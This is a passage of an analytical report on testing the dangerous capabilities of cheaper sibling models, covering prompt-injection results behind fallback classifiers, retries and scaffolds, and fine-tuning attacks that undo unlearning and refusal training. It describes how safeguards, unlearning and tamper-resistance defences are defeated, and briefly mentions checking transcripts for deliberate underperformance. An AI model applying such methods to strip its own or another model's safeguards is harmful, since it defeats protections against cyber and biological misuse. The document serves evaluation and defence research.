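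| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share handled by a fallback model | Where attacks succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks from public competitions | 23% | 1 on the fallback model, 4 on Fable 5.1 |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 95% | All on the fallback model |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | About 64% | All on the fallback model |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 on the fallback model, 1 on Fable 5.1 |
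| Browser use | 16% | 21 on fallback models, 8 on Fable 5.1 |

In both coding tests, attacks succeeded only on the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts overall, but in none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The pattern was weaker in browser use. In the test that used attacks from public competitions, attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate on the fallback model (about 0.06%) and on Fable 5.1 (0.07%).

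Without its classifier, Fable 5.1 may be less resistant to attacks than the coding results suggest. The classifier probably sent the requests that looked most like attacks to another model, so those left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist. To compare the models fairly, Anthropic would have to switch the classifiers off and send the same attacks to both. The stronger attacker did succeed against Fable 5 and Opus 5 directly, so a large model isn't necessarily safe.

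Prompt injection also differs from misuse because its victim is the user, whereas in misuse the user is the one seeking help with a cyberattack. A model could be easy to hijack and still know little about writing exploits. But flagged requests are handed to the fallback model in the same way in both cases, so that model largely determines what someone gets from them.

Anthropic treats Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, as no stronger than Opus 4.8 in cyber skills, and reports no separate cyber results for it. An evaluator who wants to know how much cyber skill the public can get from Fable 5.1 therefore has to test Opus 4.8.

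Opus 4.8 is weaker than the flagship but has real offensive skills. In another study, Anthropic gave six models 18 patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with three attempts at each and three million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the flaws and Mythos Preview triggered 14. The difference was larger when the models then had to write exploits. Mythos Preview produced eight in about 12 hours, and Opus 4.8 produced two, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page. These results measure the skill in Opus 4.8's weights, but a Fable user whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still has to get past that model's refusals and any safeguards around it.

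The fallback may also refuse fewer requests. In Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic says the fallback models may not be able to help as much, which is probably true of Opus 4.8 for cyber requests.

That is harder to say about biology. Opus 5, the fallback model that Anthropic tested for biology requests, scored about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, although Anthropic judges Opus 5 weaker at long projects. Sending a virology question to Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5 may therefore remove very little knowledge from the answer. The protection has to come mostly from Opus 5's own biology classifiers and refusals, so evaluators need to test those as thoroughly as Mythos 5's.

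### More attempts and more time

With the safeguards off, a skill test is fair only if the model has enough attempts and time. Models sometimes stop before running out of options. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, each model had up to 300 turns per attempt. In half the runs, the software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a complete exploit.

The prompt raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps, a gain of about 5%, and Mythos 5.1's from 11.80 to 12.61, a gain of about 7%. Both models had therefore been scoring slightly below their ability because they gave up early, and there is no sign that this affected Opus 5 more than Mythos 5.1.

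The average might understate the effect on full exploits. About half a step per attempt, over the 205 attempts in each half of the test, adds up to about 107 extra steps. These could be small advances on flaws that Opus 5 never fully exploited, or they could come from a few attempts that reached a full exploit instead of stalling early. Anthropic's count of 99 full exploits combines the runs with and without the prompt, so it doesn't show which happened.

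Longer runs can also change how close the sibling seems to the flagship. On ExploitGym, Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 with two hours but fell behind with six. A two-hour test alone would have made Opus 5 look almost as dangerous as Mythos 5, while understating what both could do with more time.

A time limit can also favor one model over another. Opus 5 is faster than Mythos 5 and costs half as much, so it may do more work in two hours and cost much less. An evaluator could instead give both models the same number of tokens or the same amount of money. These comparisons measure different things, and the one with equal money probably matters most to an attacker with a fixed budget.

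The UK AI Security Institute capped each attempt on its simulated networks at 100 million tokens, and warned that a higher cap would probably improve the results. Opus 5 didn't finish the two harder networks within that limit, but it might with more tokens. At Opus 5's price, which is half of Mythos 5's, 100 million input tokens would cost about $500 before any discount for repeated text.

Other researchers use far smaller budgets. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tested six models, including Opus 4.8, on 240 security challenges and counted any attempt that reached its $3 limit as a failure. The limit is a reasonable way to keep a large study affordable, but a failure at $3 is weak evidence of what a criminal could achieve with $500.

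Cheap models also allow more attempts for the same money. After OpenAI's July price cut, about 25 attempts with Luna cost as much as one with Sol. Suppose a flagship solves a task in 50% of attempts and a sibling at one twenty-fifth of the price solves it in 5%. If the attempts are independent, 25 attempts with the sibling have a 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, chance of at least one success. Someone with enough money for one flagship attempt would therefore do better to use the sibling, even though its success rate per attempt is a tenth of the flagship's.

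Repeated attempts at a task are rarely independent in practice, because a model that misunderstands the task tends to misunderstand it again. The cheaper model may be unable to do some tasks however often it tries. The attacker also has to recognise success, which is easy for an exploit that either works or doesn't but much harder for a laboratory plan. Repeated failures against a live network may also alert its defenders. Evaluators can show how much retries help by reporting the share of tasks the model solves within one, five and 25 attempts.

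### Small models in better scaffolds

A scaffold, also called a harness, can affect a small model's score more than the model's knowledge of the subject does. The scaffold determines how the model enters commands, what it sees in return and what happens when its memory fills up. A model that keeps formatting commands incorrectly will fail a hacking test without reaching the part that requires hacking.

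*Blind Spots* (2026) tested small models in four scaffolds on ordinary command-line tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights, scored 43.1 in a scaffold designed for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands, a popular general-purpose one. The weights, tasks and available context length were the same in both.

The best scaffold for a large model can be the worst for a small one. GLM-5.2, a frontier model from China, did best in a scaffold called Terminus 2, while the 9-billion-weight Tmax-9B did worst in it. *Blind Spots* suggests that the small model struggled because it had to type keystrokes into a live terminal and follow complicated formats. An evaluator who chose Terminus 2 for both models because GLM-5.2 did well in it would underestimate the smaller model, even though both were tested in the same scaffold.

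The choice of scaffold could have a large effect on a safety claim. Suppose a flagship scores 60 in both scaffolds, while its sibling scores 25.0 in one and 43.1 in the other, as Qwen3.5-9B did. The sibling would have 42% of the flagship's score in the first and 72% in the second. If the developer's policy required stronger protections above a score of 40, the sibling's score would trigger them only in the second scaffold. An attacker can use the better scaffold, so the higher score is the relevant one.

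*Blind Spots* didn't test offensive skills, so the size of its effect may not carry over to them. *Cochise* (2026) offers some evidence that the direction does, citing earlier studies in which more structured scaffolds improved smaller models' performance on security tasks involving several machines.

Other studies of general computer work also find that scaffolds have large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold shifted the score of OpenAI's small o4-mini by nearly 48 percentage points on a programming test, compared with 34 points for the larger GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) summarises a comparison of six scaffolds in which a single lightweight model's scores differed by up to 44 points.

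A better scaffold does not always help the cheaper sibling most. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), the weaker model MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% whatever the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.7's results varied widely. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* describes an experiment by Starace, who predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffold but found that, on harder tasks, the most capable model gained the most.

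The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in a minimal scaffold and a fuller one. The fuller scaffold helped stronger models less than weaker ones at repairing specific software faults, but more on open-ended work in a large codebase. Some exploitation tests resemble fault repair, and attacks on a whole network are closer to open-ended work, so an evaluator can't choose one scaffold for every test.

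Changing the scaffold sometimes has little effect on strong models' scores. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three leading models in three scaffolds on long AI research tasks. When only the best of three attempts counted, switching scaffolds changed each model's score by at most 0.035 and left the models' ranking the same. Average scores moved a little more, by up to 0.055 for the coding model Kimi K2.7. Retries may therefore hide some of a scaffold's weaknesses, at least for models this capable.

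Evaluators should test each model in several scaffolds, including one designed for models of its size, and publish both its result in a common scaffold and its best result. The common scaffold makes the comparison easy to repeat. The best result is closer to what a competent attacker would get, though still only a lower bound.

Transcripts can help evaluators tell whether a model failed because it lacked skill or because the test was poorly set up. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and an Australian partner ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges, varying the instructions and removing some tools. They also looked for failures such as giving up, persisting with implausible approaches and calling tools incorrectly. If a sibling model fails mainly by calling tools incorrectly, evaluators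 should retest it in a better scaffold before calling it safe.

A model might also fail on purpose. Anthropic examined 300 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests and 500 of its helpful-only version on biology and chemistry tests, and found no sign that deliberate underperformance had affected the results. Anthropic described the check as lightweight and ran it only on the flagship, so a claim about a low score from another model in the family needs a separate check.

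### What to disclose

A score is useful to other evaluators only if they know how the developer obtained it. Anthropic disclosed a lot about Opus 5's ExploitBench runs, as the table shows.

| What to disclose | Opus 5 on ExploitBench | Possible mistake without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools and scaffold | The test designers' scaffold, with nothing added to raise scores | Mistaking trouble with the tools for a lack of skill |
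| Attempts | Five per flaw, both with and without the prompt to keep trying | Comparing one model's best attempt with another's average |
| Budget | 300 turns and 12 hours per attempt; 30 minutes per tool call | Mistaking a lack of time for a lack of skill |
| Safeguards | Off | Mistaking a blocked skill for an absent one |

The designers originally set a limit of five hours. Anthropic raised it to 12 so that a model that thinks for longer would run out of turns before it ran out of time. Anthropic didn't report how many tokens each attempt used or what the attempts cost. An evaluator would need those figures to estimate how many attempts an attacker could afford. The lack of a custom scaffold makes the result easier to compare with others, but it also means the 99 full exploits probably aren't the most Opus 5 could produce.

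The institute's summary of its tests, which Anthropic reproduces in the Opus 5 card, gives the token limit and describes the simulated networks. It doesn't specify which tools the model had or whether any safeguards were on. The institute tested an early version of the model, which may differ from the released one.

Tests with the safeguards on also need to report the date, since the safeguards change, and which model answered each request. In the older coding test, Opus 4.8 wrote 95% of the thousands of answers, but a reader who saw only the name "Fable 5.1" would have credited them all to that model.

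## Testing suppression with fine-tuning

Jailbreaks and better tools don't change a model's weights. Someone who can change the weights can also fine-tune the model until the suppressed skill comes back, as evaluators do in relearning tests.

### When an attacker can change the weights

Fine-tuning tests matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, such as Gemma 3, Qwen3 and the small DeepSeek-R1 models. A developer can't screen requests to a copy running on someone else's computer, see how people retrain it or recall it, so any protection must be in the weights.

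Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune a private copy. The developer keeps the weights and can screen the training examples, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which attackers wrote examples that passed the screening and still weakened the model's safeguards. If a developer offered fine-tuning on a cheaper model but not on the flagship from the same family, the cheaper model would be more exposed.

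Theft is another route. A thief who copied the weights could fine-tune them freely, with no classifier in the way.

A sibling model that customers can reach only through a locked interface is much less exposed. Even if a relearning test recovers the skill, customers can't necessarily get it today. The test is still worth running on such a model, partly because its weights could be stolen and partly because the results help predict which models will be vulnerable to new jailbreaks.

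### Three results from 2024

Early unlearning methods looked very effective until someone fine-tuned the models. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced one of these methods, an early form of the activation-based RMU described earlier, together with its test questions. The developers measured how the activations changed when a prompt described the model as a novice, rather than an expert, in a subject such as penetration testing. They then trained the model to shift its activations in the novice direction on hazardous text and keep them unchanged on Wikipedia articles.

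On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the method cut accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, where guessing would give 25% in both. The score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell by only 1.5 points, although accuracy on its virology questions fell sharply. On another model, Yi-34B, an automated jailbreak worked on the original within 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But when the developers applied the method to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, its cybersecurity score recovered. They had designed the method for closed models and acknowledged that it did not protect open ones.

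That experiment left open whether the model had recovered old knowledge or learned it again from the new text. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* by fine-tuning on text that did not contain the tested knowledge. After ten such examples, the RMU version of Zephyr rose from 29.9% to 61.6% on the WMDP biology questions, close to the original model's 64.4%. Ten unrelated passages can't teach a model that much virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

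Łucki and colleagues also trained a version of Zephyr to refuse questions about hazardous biology. The same fine-tuning raised its score from 27.9% to 57.0%. In this comparison, unlearning was slightly easier to reverse than ordinary refusal training. They focused on biology because the original and unlearned models scored too similarly on the cyber questions to give stable results, so the evidence on cyber skills is weaker.

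Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that allows much more retraining without teaching the model the answers. They count a fact as removed if the mutual information between it and the weights is zero, meaning that the weights reveal nothing about it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but after perfect unlearning the weights should be the same as if it had been founded in 1949.

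They collected facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. They did the same with the original model and calculated

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts ÷ original model's accuracy on them

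with both accuracies measured after retraining. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tried.

The ratio slightly overstates the attacker's success, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 62%. The recovery rate is 89%, but a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 36% (25 ÷ 70). Subtracting those 25 points from both scores lowers the unlearned model's recovery rate to 82% (37 ÷ 45).

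When Deeb and Roger first taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then had it unlearn them, recovery rates fell below 35% for two of the three methods but stayed high for RMU. Knowledge added late seems to be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that an unlearning method demonstrated on facts a developer has just added to a model will work as well on virology the model learned from millions of web pages.

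The design is also limited for testing cyber claims because it requires facts that are independent of each other, and a skill such as programming can't be split up that way. Practice on some exploits would help a model write others even if it had never had the skill.

### What fine-tuning finds that prompting misses

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompting and fine-tuning directly. They made or collected 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 using eight methods, and attacked each version in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six were tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and the best version from each of four methods.

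| Model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With Representation Rerouting, tampering raised the score to 66%, while no prompt attack raised it above 28%. An evaluator who tried only prompts would therefore conclude that the method had removed nearly everything. TAR held up far better, but the model was barely usable, scoring about 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original.

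Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. Within 16 training steps, Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 percentage points against every suppression method that had kept the model useful. Against six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried private prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. For a closed sibling, fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might extract. The estimate may well be too high, because fine-tuning may recover some knowledge that no prompt could. All of these models came from one version of Llama 3, and other families may behave differently.

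### Defences meant to survive fine-tuning

Researchers have since developed unlearning methods whose effects are meant to last. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), one explanation for the earlier failures is that standard methods can leave a model at a sharp minimum, a setting of the weights where the unlearning holds but a small change in almost any direction undoes it. Unlearning should be harder to undo at a flatter minimum.

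Some newer results are encouraging. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a defence that can be added to negative preference optimization (NPO), a common unlearning method. After relearning on 60 samples, Zephyr-7B answered 63% of the WMDP biology questions correctly with NPO alone and 36% with the defence added. That is a large improvement, but 60 samples is very few, and someone who had downloaded the model could use thousands.

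Prompt tests and relearning tests can't replace each other, as results from another method show. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training meant to suppress dangerous uses of a subject in Qwen3.5-4B while preserving harmless ones. The control, an ordinary version of the training, looked safest against attacks that used examples in the prompt to draw out dangerous answers. These attacks worked 1.25% of the time on the control and 9.97% on the main version of the new method. But the control reached the relearning threshold in 30 steps, while the main version never reached it during the test.

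Even a "never reached" result can be misleading. A second version of the new method also stayed below the threshold, but prompt attacks worked on it 19.17% of the time, close to the 22.64% for the unmodified model. Its resistance to relearning therefore had little value, because it had hardly suppressed anything in the first place.

These defences tend to look worse the more an attacker searches for a way around them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on WMDP biology and found that none prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in TAR and in SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

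Hossain and colleagues tried to make such comparisons consistent. They ran nine types of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, and searched for the most damaging settings in each case. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. They counted an attack only if the model's score on a general exam fell by no more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 for harmful answers, including five with special defences.

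The restriction on general ability prevents a misleading result. Without it, one attack made Qwen3-8B very compliant but cut its exam score from 59% to 18%. A model weakened this way would comply with requests for help with a weapon but give useless advice.

### Smaller models in the same family

Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on larger models, which allows a rough comparison within two families. After the same type of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.81 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86. Llama 3 scored 0.83 with 8 billion weights and 0.93 with 70 billion. With a different attack, the two Qwen models scored almost the same, at 0.89 and 0.88.

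These results don't suggest that a cheaper model's refusals are much stronger or much weaker than the flagship's. The larger models may have scored slightly higher because they write more specific, convincing answers, which the scoring rewards, and not because their safeguards were easier to remove. The trials on the larger models were also preliminary, with fewer settings and only one or two attacks.

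The Qwen comparison is especially relevant because Alibaba says it distilled its smaller Qwen3 models, but the comparison doesn't test what a distilled student inherits from a teacher that has unlearned a subject. Hossain and colleagues measured whether tampering could stop models from refusing, and they excluded defences that rely on a model lacking knowledge. A smaller model in the family could stop refusing entirely and still be unable to write a working exploit.

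A proper test within a family would fine-tune the flagship and the sibling on the same hazardous subject and record how fast each improved. It would also need a control model of the sibling's size that had never learned the subject. Without that control, the sibling's slow improvement might only reflect that it learns slowly in general.

### Lee's case against cheap removal

Bruce Lee, first author of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, argues that these failures follow from how neural networks learn. Training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many skills. Removing one skill therefore means rebuilding much of the structure that the others rely on.

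Most unlearning methods change the weights only enough to disconnect the skill from the model's answers, leaving the underlying structure intact. Fine-tuning then only has to restore the connection. Lee concludes that truly removing a skill takes effort in proportion to how much structure has to change, and that the search for a robust method requiring little effort may be misguided.

The bilingual student described earlier is the strongest evidence for this view, because its imitation was already almost perfect and better imitation could not have solved the problem. Łucki and colleagues also report results consistent with it. They traced RMU's effect to 0.9% of Zephyr's weights, and when they disabled those weights, the biology score rose from 29.9% to 54.0%, so the suppression had left the knowledge largely intact.

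The best reply is that this explains why existing methods fail but doesn't show that every low-compute method must fail. Lee acknowledges having no formal argument that they must. UNDO, the method that damages a model's weights and then repairs them, needed about 30% of the compute of full retraining to get about half the robustness. But UNDO damages all the weights equally. If some weights matter more to the unwanted skill than others, a developer who could find them might damage only those and have much less to repair. Lee and colleagues consider this promising but haven't tested it.

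Another reply is that safety may not require complete removal. Deeb and Roger point out that making the knowledge too hard to recover could be enough. A defence that raised the number of documents needed for recovery from ten to a hundred thousand would stop some attackers, even if traces of the skill remained.

Lee's argument is convincing for the methods tested so far, but much less certain for all future ones. If a developer claims to have removed a skill from a finished model for a small fraction of its training cost, an evaluator should be sceptical and ask for strong relearning results.

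### Keeping the skill out from the start

Leaving the hazardous text out of training avoids the problem that Lee describes, because the structure never forms. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

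The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on the biology questions. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. Since models that never saw the subject resisted for thousands of steps, a model that recovers within 16 was probably not learning from scratch. The comparison with the earlier studies is rough, because the studies used different models and attacks.

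Fine-tuning on harmless text showed especially clearly which models were hiding knowledge and which lacked it. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia text, the ones built on filtered data learned no more about biological threats. But a model protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, quickly lost its protection. A customer who fine-tuned such a model on company documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

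Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were easy to answer with a particular research abstract and hard without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made them worse at this, so the two defences complement each other. However, no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied text. A sibling model that can search the web may therefore regain some of the knowledge that filtering removed, at least where that knowledge is easy to find.

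These results may not carry over to commercial models. The test models were weaker than others of their size and had no training as chatbots or agents. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered only biology text, and hacking text would be harder to filter because it overlaps with ordinary programming. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity.

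Gradient routing confines a skill instead of leaving it out. Before training, the developer sets aside a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject. Training then directs what the model learns from hazardous text into those weights, which the developer can delete afterwards. Selective Gradient Masking, introduced in 2025, is a newer version of gradient routing.

This could suit a model family well, because a developer could train one model, give vetted customers the complete version and sell everyone else a version with those weights deleted. But the developer must decide before training what to confine, and some of the skill may spread into the ordinary weights through text that nobody labelled as hazardous. An evaluator would need to run a relearning test on the reduced version and ideally compare the result with that of a model trained on filtered data.

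### Reading a relearning curve

A relearning curve plots a model's score on the suppressed subject against the amount of fine-tuning. It is hard to interpret without the curve of a model that never had the skill. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, even the model that had never learned multiplication and division reached about 50% by the end of the relearning test.

The example below uses invented scores on a four-option test.

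| Tokens of fine-tuning | Suppressed sibling | Model that never had the skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 1 million | 52% | 29% |
| 10 million | 61% | 38% |
| 100 million | 66% | 61% |

The sibling reached 61% after 10 million tokens, while the other model took 100 million, which shows that the sibling still had most of what it needed. Both models start at the level of guessing and end only five points apart, so an evaluator who looked only at the first and last rows might wrongly conclude that the developer had removed the skill.

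Finding the second model is the hard part. O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered models, which researchers can use to check a method at that size. Only the developer could train a close match for a commercial sibling, and doing so would be expensive. An evaluator without a match can borrow Łucki and colleagues' approach and fine-tune the sibling on unrelated text. Because that text can't teach the hazardous subject, a jump in the model's score on the subject means the skill was hidden. If the score doesn't move, the skill may be gone, or the fine-tuning may have been too weak to reveal it.

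Changing the attack's settings can reverse the conclusion. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened attack on Qwen3-8B, and it cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the defences in that experiment, including Booster, scored at least 0.82. An evaluator should try several learning rates and training methods and report the combination that restores the most skill without ruining the model. The comparison model should get the same search. Otherwise, the suppressed model may seem to relearn faster only because the evaluator tried more settings on it.

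The curve can also rise for reasons unrelated to the skill. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can improve a lot by learning how such tests are usually written. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, the scores often rose, and they suspect the models had learned shortcuts of this kind. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

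The number of training steps is a poor measure of effort unless the evaluator also reports how much text each step used. O'Brien and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of 16 passages each, or 160,000 passages in all. A larger batch could have covered the same text in far fewer steps. The training took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which a small company could easily afford. Good training text may be harder to get. The attack went twice through a collection of 24,453 documents that researchers had already assembled, and O'Brien and colleagues think a comparable set of truly dangerous material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. A cheaper model that resists fine-tuning on ten documents but not on 20,000 may offer reasonable protection against a novice but little against a well-funded group.

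## Assigning risk across the whole family

A relearning curve or a score on a simulated network describes one model under one set of conditions. Developers usually haven't run every test on every model in a family, but they still have to decide how dangerous each one is and how much protection it needs. They follow different rules for rating models with missing test results, so a cheaper model's rating depends on its developer's rules as well as its skills.

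OpenAI and Anthropic both rate models against capability thresholds, the skill levels at which their safety policies require stronger protections. OpenAI's two main levels are High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks someone can carry out, for example by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. It is Critical if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a goal.

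Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use existing weapons. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

### Rules for rating a sibling

The most direct rule is to rate each model by its own test results. This measures the product customers will use and requires no assumptions about how the developer made it. But a model that does badly because of a poor scaffold or too few attempts will get weaker protections than it needs. Full testing is also expensive, especially when it includes trials with people, and Anthropic released five new models or pairs of models between July and November 2026.

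Another rule gives every size the same rating. In July, OpenAI treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Mistakes under this rule are mostly on the safe side. If Luna doesn't deserve its High rating, some harmless users run into unnecessary blocks, but nobody gets a dangerous model without protections. But a developer who had removed a sibling model's cyber skills would get the same rating as one who had done nothing, and so would have less reason to try.

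OpenAI rated Terra and Luna High in cybersecurity because both reached that threshold in their own tests. It ran the main test for the Critical level only on Sol, which searched browsers and other well-defended software at length but did not complete a working exploit by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below Critical, and extended that conclusion to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on easier tests.

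OpenAI argues that the sibling is no more skilled than the flagship and the flagship is below the threshold, so the sibling must be below it too. The logic is valid, but it only helps when the flagship is below the threshold. If the flagship is above it, the sibling could be on either side.

The claim that s ≤ f must also hold for the skill in question. OpenAI's hacking challenges support it for cybersecurity. It is less certain in biology, where Terra had the best adjusted score on one test. On the tests aimed at the Critical level, OpenAI gives results for only one of the three sizes, Sol. On two of those tests, Sol scored so far below OpenAI's provisional thresholds (7.6% against 30%, and 13.7% against 90%) that a small lead for Terra wouldn't matter. On the third, predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble, Sol scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, so there is less room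 for error.

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, the strongest model it had already assessed, to judge whether the new model added risk. This is efficient, and because both models take the same tests, some errors in the tests cancel out. But any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5. The comparison can also leave out differences in access. Mythos 5 went to vetted customers while Opus 5 went on general sale, and a slightly less skilled model could still do more harm if more people can use it.

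Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports that cover all its current models together. Each report describes how the models' skills, the likely threats and the protections relate to one another, and the system card for each later model explains what has changed. These reports are a natural place to assess risks that involve several models, but they go out of date quickly because Anthropic doesn't publish a new one with every release. Readers have to combine the last report with a series of updates. On the risk that Opus 5 might act against its developer's wishes, for example, Anthropic refers readers to an update on Mythos Preview and to the system card for Fable 5.

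### From exemptions to High ratings

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August with Claude Opus 4.1, explains that the company's policy required comprehensive tests for catastrophic risks only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had them. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic ran automated tests on it voluntarily.

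The rule sensibly guarded against gradual change by comparing each new model with the last fully tested one, not with the previous release. Two successive threefold gains would have triggered new tests, since the second model would be nine times ahead of the baseline. But the rule suited successive versions of one model better than families, because a sibling that stayed behind the flagship would never be notably more capable than it, however dangerous both became.

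Anthropic did test its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out that October. It released the model under AI Safety Level 2, a set of safety and security measures, although Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had the stricter Level 3. Anthropic ran the tests to confirm that Haiku 4.5 didn't need Level 3, and mainly compared it with Sonnet 4, an older Level 2 model.

Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 in three of the five biology evaluations. On one long virology task it scored higher than Sonnet 4, 0.76 to 0.60, but on another it scored lower, 0.17 to 0.58. On a set of virology questions with images it scored 0.32, below Sonnet 4's 0.36 but above the experts' average of 0.221. Anthropic considered the results, taken together, sufficient to rule out Level 3. So even when a developer tests a sibling model directly, the rating can depend on how the developer weighs conflicting scores.

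By May 2026, OpenAI was giving a High rating to one of its fast chat models, GPT-5.5 Instant. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes it as the first Instant model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI released the model at a low reasoning setting but based the cyber rating on tests at a very high one, which lets the model work on a problem for longer. Even at the higher setting, GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than the main GPT-5.5 model.

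It makes sense to rate a model at a setting that customers don't get, because a developer can change a setting much more easily than it can retrain a model. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated GPT-5.6 models and gave some paying users a slider to control how much effort Sol puts into an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplement on these August versions, reports capability tests at maximum effort and ordinary safety tests at the lowest setting in use. This combination is sensible because the capability tests are meant to find the most a model can do, while most people use the low settings.

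Small models have clearly gained offensive skills since Haiku 4.5, but the ratings alone don't show how much. Level 2 and High come from different companies' policies, and part of the change in ratings may reflect more cautious rules.

### When a developer can skip costly studies

Anthropic may omit uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, for models that don't advance the capability frontier. It reasons that the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. It left out studies with human participants for Opus 4.1, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5.

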